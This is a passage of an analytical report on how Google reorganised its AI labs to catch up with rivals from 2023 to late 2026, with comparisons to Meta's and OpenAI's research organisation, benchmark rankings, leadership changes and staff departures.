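Dean dates Gemini's lead in long context to version 1.5. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a million tokens is enough for about a thousand pages or several hours of video. Long contexts are difficult because standard attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A million tokens is about eight times as many as 128,000, a length Dean mentions as a common limit, but requires about 61 times as many comparisons.

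Google tested the feature by hiding a single fact in a long text and asking the model to find it. That test soon became too easy, and Dean now prefers harder ones that require the model to find several facts or use the whole text. He also relies on internal tests that Google keeps out of the training data, because public tests may leak into that data.

NotebookLM came from Google Labs, which Pichai had revived after its closure in the Google+ years. By November 2025 it had more than 13,000 reviews on Apple's App Store, averaging 4.8 out of five stars.

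Google kept some room for small projects while it concentrated most of its resources on Gemini, and each effort helped the other. Long context would have remained an experiment without a very large training effort, and NotebookLM would have been a much weaker product without a good model that could read long documents. This resembles the sequence that Aghion and colleagues recommend, in which researchers have freedom while an idea is uncertain and receive more direction once it is close to a product. But two successes reveal little about how many other small projects Google stopped, or never started, because it had allocated the chips to Gemini.

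### From Gemini to Gemini 3

By 2025 people inside Google called DeepMind the company's "engine room". DeepMind developed the models, and divisions such as search and cloud built products on them. Those divisions had been used to running their own affairs. A source at a rival lab told Kantrowitz that Pichai gave DeepMind the authority to make the critical decisions, and that those decisions came faster as a result. A Google employee said hundreds of engineers moved to DeepMind from search, the company's most important business.

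Pichai also took part in model and product reviews, and added six-week product launch cycles alongside the annual one. Liz Reid became the sole head of search, a job several leaders had previously shared.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. It topped LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it publicly and told colleagues that Google had passed OpenAI in some areas. According to Fortune (2026), Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals. OpenAI declared a code red of its own soon afterwards.

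Google's catch-up time depends on which of these launches counts.

| What counts as catching up | When Google managed it | Time since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that anyone could try | March 2023 | under 4 months |
| A model reported as comparable | December 2023 | about 12 months |
| A model ahead of its rivals | November 2025 | about 36 months |

Twelve months is the closest figure to a catch-up time in the usual sense, but it slightly understates the delay, because Google's largest Gemini model, which produced its best results, did not reach the public until February 2024. On the other hand, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, a week before Bard opened, so by December 2023 Google had caught up with a product that was nine months old.

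The thirty-six-month figure measures the time taken to pass a rival, which is harder than matching one. Microsoft took about three years to nearly match Netscape's browser, and Nokia never matched the iPhone. Google's record looks good by comparison, but Google started with much more relevant research than either company.

Google took longer to win users than to improve its models. In March 2025, more than a year after Gemini had become comparable to ChatGPT, ChatGPT still handled more than eight times as many queries a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the number of people regularly using Gemini more than doubled in the year to May 2026, to 900 million. Gemini therefore had fewer than 450 million regular users in May 2025, while ChatGPT had about 800 million users by November 2025. The companies may count users differently, but Gemini was probably well behind for most of the time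 that its models were good enough to compete.

### Did the clash of cultures cancel the gains?

Six days after the merger, Brian Lee, the former Brain researcher, wrote in Modern Descartes that he expected cancelled projects and departures. He thought the clash between DeepMind's top-down culture and Brain's bottom-up one would result in no net gain in efficiency, or a loss. He also wrote that neither side had won.

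The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* summarises a report in The Information, whose sources said the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind had not gone smoothly. They described Hassabis as unhappy with Google's focus on commercial products and with the number of employees leaving for OpenAI. He had considered leaving Google before the merger. He also made some changes to restore the standing of pure research, which casts doubt on the claim that his culture had prevailed.

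Hassabis has been much more positive in public interviews. He told Big Technology that the merger was going "really well", and in April 2026 he credited it with a return to start-up pace, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). As head of the merged lab, he could hardly criticise it in public, so his praise needs some discounting, as do the anonymous complaints.

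Many of the people who lost freedom came from DeepMind, the lab with the more directed culture. A former engineer there told Fortune (2026) that those who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind also began holding back some of its papers for six months. A good part of the conflict seems to have been between research and products, rather than between directed and undirected researchers, as Lee had described it. People who had been happy to pursue a scientific goal under Hassabis's direction did not necessarily want him to direct them to build a better chatbot.

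Some of the change had begun before the merger. In February 2023 Dean told his staff at Google Research to hold off sharing their work outside the company. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes a Washington Post report that he had run Google Research like a university until then, and that the department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Brain's researchers would probably have lost much of their freedom to publish even if Google had kept the two labs separate.

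Lee's stronger claim, that the turbulence would cancel the gains, looks wrong for the period up to November 2025, because the merger led to the best model in the industry. Two separate labs with the same chips and urgency might also have built something good, though, and there is no way to test this. The harm from departures also takes time to appear. If the people who left would have had the next important idea, Google would not have noticed the loss by the time it launched Gemini 3.

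### How much of it was central direction?

Google had several advantages that would have helped it under almost any organisational structure. It designs its own AI chips, so it depended less than its rivals on Nvidia, whose chips were scarce. By November 2025 other companies wanted Google's chips too, and Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was in talks to use them. Google planned $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, and search alone brought in about three-quarters of that amount, $56.6 billion, in the third quarter. According to Axios, Google was financing a smaller share of its AI expansion with debt than the other large cloud companies were.

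Google could also put a new model in front of an enormous number of people through search, Gmail, YouTube and Android phones. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) contrasts these strengths with Google's need to defend a "vast empire", a need that OpenAI and Anthropic do not have.

Google already had its own chips, plenty of cash and billions of users in 2021, when it had not released LaMDA to the public, so these advantages alone cannot explain why it started to catch up after 2022. They may well be why central direction worked once Google tried it. If Pichai had merged two labs at a company that had to rent its chips and borrow to pay for them, the merger might have achieved much less.

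Several other things changed at about the same time. ChatGPT had removed most of the reason to hold a chatbot back, Google was spending more on compute, reviews became easier to pass, and Pichai merged the labs. The order of events helps a little to separate the effects of these changes. When Bard opened in March 2023, its team had permission, urgency and about 100 reassigned people, but the labs were still separate, and the product was poor. Gemini followed the merger and was much better. That fits the view that orders and easier reviews can produce a quick launch, while a good model requires pooled experts and compute. This evidence is weak because Google also had nine more months to work on Gemini, and any AI lab's models would have improved in that time.

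Central direction explains only part of Google's improvement. DeepMind was already centrally directed before 2023, yet it released no popular chatbot. Pichai then gave it a different goal, Google Brain's staff and the two labs' combined chips.

Google was also fortunate in its rivals. OpenAI had about 800 million users in November 2025 but sold no advertising, so it took up people's time but took little of the advertising revenue that paid for Gemini. Kantrowitz adds that AI had advanced more slowly than its promoters promised, which gave Google time to adjust. If ChatGPT had carried good advertisements from its first year, Google might have had to catch up while its search business shrank, and the three years it took could easily have been too long.

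## Google behind again in 2026: coding tools and the DeepMind reorganisation

Within about half a year, Google lost the lead it had won with Gemini 3, largely because its models were worse than its rivals' at writing software. By then it had one main AI lab, one family of models and a chief executive who reviewed them himself, so scattered research is a poor explanation for this second delay.

Programmers use AI coding tools to write, test and repair software. The most advanced tools are agents, which work through long tasks on their own, running the code and correcting their mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became the most popular. In a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives, Parmy Olson calls coding the most lucrative part of AI. She adds that many researchers see it as the fastest route to human-level AI, because an AI that writes code can improve its own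 design.

### From first place to tenth

Early in 2026 Google still looked strong. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro led by four points on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The model also ranked first in agent-based coding, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In April it shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and then both companies released better ones.

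That month Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that DeepMind had to move faster. Anthropic had just previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Brin urged key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini.

In May Google presented its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, after internal tests showed that the model still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding. Google said in August that it was still testing the model. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google had silently cancelled it. By early September Google's best released model was a small one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked tenth on the index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini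 Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

Google fell far behind partly because rival models improved so quickly. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests how well agents carry out command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4 percent, while the best rival models scored around 60 percent by September. A company could have the best coding model in the winter and trail by a wide margin by the end of the summer without its model getting any worse.

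### Preparing for the wrong rival

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One of them dated the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot. An employee who had helped train the models gave much the same explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. These sources are anonymous, and the employee may be one of the three engineers. But a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

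If the engineers are right, central direction contributed to the delay. Google had concentrated its people and compute on matching ChatGPT, which had worked very well by November 2025. But this left less of both for coding tools, whose importance was not evident from ChatGPT's success. A lab that gave researchers more autonomy might not have done better, since they might have ignored coding too, but anyone interested in it could have started without first changing the whole lab's priorities.

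Shapiro's broader argument fits Google's neglect of coding tools better than the replacement effect does. Google had a much stronger reason to work on chatbots, which threatened its main business, than on tools for programmers. The replacement effect does not explain the neglect directly, because a coding tool would take few sales from search advertising.

The mistake mattered more once coding tools began to spread beyond programmers. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, which lets people who cannot program hand over work such as organising files or drafting documents. This spread is a little like disruption in Christensen's sense, except that Claude Code was neither cheap nor inferior.

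### Several tools for the same job

Google had several overlapping coding products. The column in Advisor Perspectives lists Jules, Gemini Code Assist, Firebase Studio and Antigravity, which came out of a $2.4 billion deal for the start-up Windsurf in 2025. Olson attributes the overlap to Google's promotion system. She writes that a product launch is the strongest item in an engineer's case for promotion, so managers launch something and then move to another team. The former product director of Jules, who left for OpenAI, called this "a systems problem" and said different teams had different incentives.

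Suppose improving an existing tool is worth 10 to Google, while launching a second one is worth only 3 because most of its users would come from the first. If promotion depends on launches, an ambitious engineer will build the second tool. A senior manager can order the teams to merge their products, and Google has said it is bringing its coding efforts together under Antigravity. But if promotion still depends on launches after the merger, engineers will have the same reason to build separate tools again.

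Overlapping tools were probably a secondary cause of the lag. Google had launched products that competed with each other for years, including years when it did well, and the DeepMind engineers complained about the model, not the tools. A single excellent tool would still have lost to Claude Code if it ran on a weak model. Google had centralised the work on its models but left its coding products divided, so both explanations can be partly true.

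### Chips that customers also want

Google rents many of its AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies. By spring 2026, its cloud division had a backlog of more than $460 billion in signed contracts, nearly double the figure a quarter earlier. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said in *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star. The search division, cloud customers and Google's researchers all want the chips.

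As customers' demand for chips rises, Google gives up more revenue by letting researchers use them freely. Suppose a project has one chance in twenty of producing something worth 160, so it is worth 8 on average. Google should let the project go ahead if it could rent out the same chips for 5, but not if the rent rises to 10, even though the idea is as good as before. Much of the freedom at Google Brain dates from a time when few outsiders would have paid much for the chips and models were small enough that a researcher needed few of them.

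Kan and colleagues argue that the cloud division won the contest for compute inside Google. They estimate that Google is selling more than 20 percent of the TPUs it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors. They put Gemini's revenue at $12 billion a year and expect outside sales of AI services and chips to reach about $200 billion. Given those figures, Google might reasonably prefer to supply the leading AI labs rather than beat them. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI overall without the best model.

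Sundar Pichai has said that Google's leaders make sure DeepMind has the compute it needs for its most advanced models, because everything else depends on those models. If so, the compute shortage mainly affected research outside Gemini and does little to explain why Gemini was bad at coding.

The account of Ioannis Antonoglou, a former Gemini researcher, comes closer to an explanation. He thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, when a lab refines a model for particular kinds of work, such as coding. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, expected the next big advance to be reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They left in 2024 to found the start-up ReflectionAI. Labs have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train coding agents, so the two were probably right, but people who left can look wiser in hindsight than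 they were, and many others no doubt made predictions that failed. DeepMind's managers also seem to have made this decision about compute themselves, before cloud customers wanted so many of the chips.

### Less room to choose and to publish

Google still sets aside some compute for individual researchers, a remnant of Brain's credit system, but it sets aside less while it is training a large model. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, according to Andrew Dai, then a researcher there, and some people abandoned their work.

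Dai also said that researchers who want more chips tend to choose short projects whose results might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, described a "carrot" of compute, promotion and a share in the glory, and a "stick" of no chips at all. March's argument about exploration and exploitation predicts this result, since each researcher can see which kind of proposal gets chips.

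In summer 2025 Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Gemini could not tell, and neither could its rivals' models. Dai thought this weakness was worth fixing but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left and founded Elorian, which works on visual reasoning. A bottom-up culture is supposed to let researchers pursue discoveries like this. Whether Google was wrong to pass it up depends on how well Elorian does.

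Researchers also have less freedom to publish. Google now requires its AI scientists to wait six months before publishing, so it can check whether their results would be useful for Gemini. Google has an obvious reason for the rule, since its transformer paper helped OpenAI. But six months is long enough for another lab to publish the same result first, and the wait applies even to work that Gemini never uses. According to the column in Advisor Perspectives, office politics can also make it difficult to contribute to Gemini, so some researchers can neither publish quickly nor get their work into a product.

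### Why people left

In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Shazeer was one of Gemini's technical leaders and had left Google once before because it would not release his chatbot. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on both AlphaFold and Gemini, also joined Anthropic.

The clearest evidence that lost autonomy drove people away comes from those who founded companies. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute if she stayed, but she left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence. She says she has about as much compute there as Google had offered, so only her control over it changed. "I don't need to ask like 10 layers above me for permission," she told Bloomberg. Dai said that a start-up can count on keeping the compute it has paid for. However, founders also have a financial reason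 to leave, since they own a large part of the new company, and an interest in making independence sound attractive to recruits.

It is much less clear that Shazeer and Jumper left for the same reason. Nolan quotes neither of them on why they left. OpenAI and Anthropic also concentrate their staff and compute on a few large models, so a researcher who mainly wanted to choose their own projects would gain little by moving there. The employees Nolan interviewed mentioned aggressive recruiting, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares before a company went public. Google responded with large bonuses for some staff.

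Pay probably mattered less to the most famous researchers, who were already very rich. They may have cared more about the prestige of working at a leading lab. If so, Google's lag caused some of the departures, which then made it harder to catch up. Overwork added to the problem. One DeepMind engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that such constant pressure burns people out. Brin had recommended 60-hour weeks a year earlier.

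Google's contract with the Pentagon was another reason people left. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June, and people told Axios that it often came up in exit interviews. But the deal came months after the decisions that the engineers blame for the weak coding models, so it could have worsened the delay but did not start it. It also does not explain Shazeer's move to OpenAI, which signed a similar contract. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use might have attracted some of those who went there.

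Google denies that people are leaving in large numbers over the contract or that low morale has held back its models. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and that more than 90 percent of people offered AI jobs accept. Those figures are reassuring about the average employee, but they are a poor measure of the loss of a few people who led Gemini, because their departure would barely change the rate.

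### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Pichai announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. He would report to Pichai and oversee Gemini, research on advanced AI, the Gemini app and the teams that make tools for developers. Pichai and Hassabis each explained the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, where Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

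Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" and that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". Kavukcuoglu had already become Google's chief AI architect, reporting to Pichai, while still reporting to Hassabis as chief technology officer. He moved from London to California at about that time, according to Reuters. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Hassabis had kept formal authority over Gemini after much of the real authority had passed to his deputy. The announcement gave Kavukcuoglu the formal authority as well, so it probably changed the daily running of Gemini less than the headlines implied.

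The reorganisation removed a layer between Pichai and the people building the models. It also put the models and the developer tools under one person, which should make disputes between the teams easier to settle. The next day, staff learned that some teams would move out of DeepMind into the rest of Google.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that many colleagues were upset about losing some of their independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. People close to the company had described tension between the two offices well before August. None of these accounts includes an example of a coding decision that the tension delayed, so it is hard to judge how much the tension contributed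 to the lag.

Some employees also said they rarely saw Hassabis, while Brin worked closely with the Gemini team. Google said Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Constantin (2026), in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, cites a report that Hassabis had been handing over management for a year because he preferred science to running a technology business. If that is right, Hassabis was already stepping back from running the lab during part of Google's most difficult year.

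Jeff Dean left on the same day. He had proposed the single model that became Gemini, and he was still one of its technical leaders. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's leaders. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is investing in it and will supply compute. Google said the departures were unrelated to Hassabis's change of role, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

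Dean did give a reason that concerns autonomy. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that outside a public company, the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. But freedom from shareholders is somewhat different from a researcher's freedom to choose projects inside a lab, and Dean himself had complained that Google's researchers were too fragmented. *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan for Discovery Loop was only weeks old, so it is unlikely that the four had been trying to leave for long.

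### Gemini 4

Google recovered quickly. It gave selected users the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September and opened it to paying customers in mid-October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and noted that Google had gone more than seven months without releasing anything above its small Flash models. Google released three more models by 18 November, including Hydrogen, a cheaper one for everyday coding.

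| Model | First available | Intelligence Index | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September, selected users | 53 on an older version, level with GPT-6 Astra | Not ranked at launch |
| Carbon | 28 October, selected users | 59, first | 59, second to Claude Opus 5.5 on 62 |
| Neon | 18 November, public | 61, third | 59, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 |

Carbon led its closest rivals by only one or two points, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, and most people could not yet use it. Three weeks later, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of both Carbon and Neon. Still, Kan and colleagues were badly wrong in August when they put Google's chance of reaching the top again at zero, since Carbon did so less than twelve weeks later.

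The improvement in coding is the more important result. Artificial Analysis (2026) singled out Carbon's coding score because Google had long done poorly at coding. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon running in Antigravity scored about the same as Anthropic's best models running in Claude Code. Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores from different months are not comparable, since Carbon and Opus 5.5 both scored four points lower in November than in October.

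On the overall index, Google took about half a year to catch up, from the spring releases that overtook it to Argon. In coding it took more than a year if the gap opened in summer 2025, as one engineer believed, but perhaps nine months or less if Gemini 3.1 Pro's good results in early 2026 are a fair guide. None of these estimates shows that programmers have switched to Google. In the summer, no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and a good score in November would take time to change that.

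The August reorganisation probably deserves little of the credit for Argon or Carbon. Google said it had started training Gemini 4 before the change, and Hassabis praised the model's progress in the note announcing the reorganisation. The model was in post-training by 24 September, according to *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* (Golberg, 2026). Argon reached its first users 56 days after Kavukcuoglu took over, too short a time to plan, train and test a new flagship. Dean and Vinyals led Gemini until the day they left, and Shazeer until June, so some of the credit belongs to people who had left before the release.

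Brin's demands in April are a more plausible example of central direction that helped, because they came about five months before Argon and engineers said coding had become a big focus by August. But staff could also see for themselves that Google was behind, and it is impossible to separate their influence from his. The reorganisation may have had more effect on the later stages, such as post-training and the decision to release four models in seven weeks, although a single large training effort can also yield several models close together, whoever is in charge.

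For the same reason, Gemini 4 does not show that Google can easily do without the people who left. They had already contributed to it. The first models planned and built entirely without them will be a better test, and those may not appear until 2027.

By December DeepMind was making many products besides models. *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes recent releases including a service for running AI agents, another command-line tool for developers, speech software and a generator of interactive virtual worlds. Several of Google's product teams had moved into the lab over the previous few years. Kavukcuoglu therefore manages more people and products than Hassabis did in 2023, with more projects competing for the same chips.

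Google also has less spare money for those chips than it had during its first recovery. On the day of Carbon's release, Alphabet reported that it had spent about $9 billion more cash than it took in during the third quarter, its second quarterly shortfall in a row. Advertising revenue was about $1.4 billion below expectations, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 10 percent at one point in after-hours trading.

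## Meta and OpenAI: two AI labs under pressure from rivals

Google caught up twice after concentrating its researchers and chips on Gemini, but it also had unusual advantages, so it is hard to tell from Google alone how much the concentration helped. Meta is a useful comparison because it too had a famous lab whose researchers chose their own work. OpenAI was ahead of Google in 2022 but had fallen behind by late 2025.

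### FAIR and the product group

Facebook set up its AI research lab, FAIR, in 2013 and hired Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun, a professor at New York University, had helped invent the type of neural network used to recognise images. FAIR's researchers picked their own subjects, published their findings and often released their code. One result was PyTorch, a set of tools that overtook Google's TensorFlow.

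FAIR also made Meta's first well-known language model, Llama, which came out in February 2023. That month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered people from several teams into a product group for generative AI, usually called GenAI, and kept FAIR separate. GenAI built the later versions of Llama. The Decoder reports that LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first one.

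This looked like a sensible way to protect exploration from exploitation, since each had its own unit and Zuckerberg could overrule both. It seemed to work for a while. In Meta's own tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also published the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, so anyone could download and run it.

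### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics widely called it a flop (Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). Many outside researchers who repeated Meta's tests got different results from those it published (Briefly's *Yann LeCun*). Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led GenAI, blamed differences between the cloud services people used (Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*). Meta had also entered a version tuned for conversation in LMArena's public ranking, different from the one people could download.

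LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization".

LeCun was not on the team and was leaving the company when he said this, so he may not be impartial. But outsiders had suspected much the same within days of the launch. Nokia's executives had no such warning about their phones, because few people outside the company could examine unfinished software. Because Meta usually released its models' weights, outsiders could expose an exaggerated result much more easily, though only after Meta's reputation had been damaged.

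Llama 4's failure is weak evidence against letting researchers choose their work. FAIR had that freedom, but GenAI, which Zuckerberg had created to make products, built Llama 4. FAIR's independence may have hurt Llama indirectly by keeping people who could have improved it on other work. But Meta already had a team dedicated to developing Llama, and that team still fell behind.

Part of the problem was that rivals had moved to reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first in September 2024. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) scores the two Llama 4 models at 18 and 13 on its Intelligence Index and notes that neither was a reasoning model.

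### A new lab

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also hired heavily from its rivals, including the division's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI. Engineers had already been moving in the other direction. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer quoted in *Calvin's reflections on OpenAI*, described a "very significant" flow from Meta to OpenAI.

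These deals brought Meta knowledge that it lacked. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he needed few people's agreement to spend $14.3 billion on another company, which no group of researchers at FAIR could have done. The hiring is probably the clearest way that authority at the top helped Meta.

The new division also took in FAIR. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure teams, but not the small group of mostly new hires building the next large models. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility.

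Wang's reason resembles Sah and Stiglitz's point about too many reviewers. But Meta could have required fewer approvals without dismissing researchers. Cutting FAIR while sparing the model builders also moved money from exploration to exploitation, whether or not it sped up decisions.

### LeCun's objections

LeCun announced his departure in November 2025. When an interviewer asked about working under Wang, who is much younger, LeCun said Wang was not telling him what to do, adding, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." Futurism reports that his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, should give him freedom similar to what he once had at Meta.

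LeCun also thought Wang was the wrong person to run a research organisation. He acknowledged that Wang learned fast and knew what he did not know, but said Wang had no research experience and did not know what would attract researchers or put them off (Briefly's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*). LeCun predicted that more people would leave.

LeCun mainly disagreed with Zuckerberg about the goal. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he preferred world models, which learn how things behave and predict what will happen next. Zuckerberg was putting Meta's money into language models and products built on them. This disagreement was separate from the complaint about being given orders. If Zuckerberg had directed everyone at Meta to work on world models, LeCun would have had much less to object to, though FAIR's other researchers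 would have lost just as much freedom.

Nobody was giving LeCun orders, so he probably lost influence and resources. A famous scientist can stay free to choose his own projects while the company assigns its chips and best staff to other work. Meta's choice was reasonable if it mainly wanted to catch OpenAI and Google within a year or two, because world models were a long way from a product. If LeCun turns out to be right, the decision will have done Meta a great deal of harm, but none of it would appear in the company's current rankings.

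### Did the new lab close the gap?

In early 2026 Meta was developing two models, code-named Mango and Avocado, for release by the middle of the year. It met that schedule by releasing Muse Spark on 8 April, a year after Llama 4 and nine months after forming the new lab. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, up from 18 for Llama 4 and behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis wrote that Meta had essentially closed the gap in one release. Some of the gain came from making a reasoning model, as Meta's rivals had done for more than a year.

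Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at long tasks. *Life After Llama* says Meta presented the model as proof that its redesign worked and as a base for larger models. It was also Meta's first model without open weights. LeCun's old lab had built its reputation by publishing, so Meta gave up some openness along with some of its researchers' independence, much as Google did when it began delaying papers.

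Meta then released improved models every month or two. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers July, OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* covers August and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) covers September. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives the October scores, from the launch of Muse Wonder Full. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version two weeks later. Scores from different months are not on the same scale, so only the gap within each row means much.

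| When | Meta's best model | Its score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Late October, new index | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | 58 | 8 or more |

By mid-October Meta had nearly caught up, with only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it. Much of the gap then reopened under the new index, though Meta's model had not changed. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top five places, and Google came next with a score of 50. Muse Wonder Full led only one of the nine tests, on reading business documents, and the standard Muse Wonder model scored 44 (Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026)).

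Muse Spark 1.3 fell even further. In September it was behind only two families of Anthropic models. On the new index it scores 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Newer releases account for part of the fall, but the tests also changed. Sixty percent of the new index uses private questions or hidden answers, which a lab can't easily prepare for.

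After Llama 4, people will suspect that Meta trained its models to do well on popular tests. The index figures don't prove this, because the new version of the index also gives more weight to scientific work and hard coding tasks, and Meta's models may be worse at those. Meta addresses the suspicion in *Muse Wonder* (2026), which compares its models' scores on the kinds of task they were trained for with their scores on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the results for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta credits a larger and stronger underlying model, which is plausible, but Meta chose the tasks used in the comparison.

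Even on the less favorable index, Meta is much closer to the leaders than it was with Llama 4. Muse Ember, a cheap model Meta released in November, matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index at about a third of the cost. It also beats Haiku as a coding agent, 46 to 37, when each runs in its own company's tool.

The reorganisation probably narrowed the gap. Meta says it spent the fourteen months before Muse Wonder on a "ground-up overhaul" and rebuilt its technology "from first principles", which would have been difficult for managers who had to defend the old system. But Meta also replaced the leaders of its language-model work, hired experts who had built rival models, and trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that can draw a gigawatt of power. A good deal of the improvement may have come from the hiring and the money, and GenAI might also have improved with those people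 and that much compute.

### How OpenAI chose its research

People who worked at OpenAI give a mixed account of whether direction from the top made the company fast. If it had, rivals could reasonably have copied how OpenAI was organised.

French-Owen spent just over a year at OpenAI, during which it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. In a July 2025 essay, he described the company, especially its research, as bottom-up. Good ideas could come from anyone, and when he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, there wasn't one. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025), a commentary on the essay, includes his comparison of Los Alamos to the early company, which he described as a group of scientists and tinkerers who accidentally produced a hugely popular app.

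Los Alamos is an odd model of free research, because the US government brought scientists there to build one weapon. They had a lot of freedom in how they built it but could not choose a different goal. In that respect, Los Alamos may resemble OpenAI more closely than French-Owen intended. He wrote that most ideas about training began as small experiments, and that the promising ones went into a larger run. A researcher could try a small experiment without asking for many chips, but somebody senior had to decide which results belonged in the large model.

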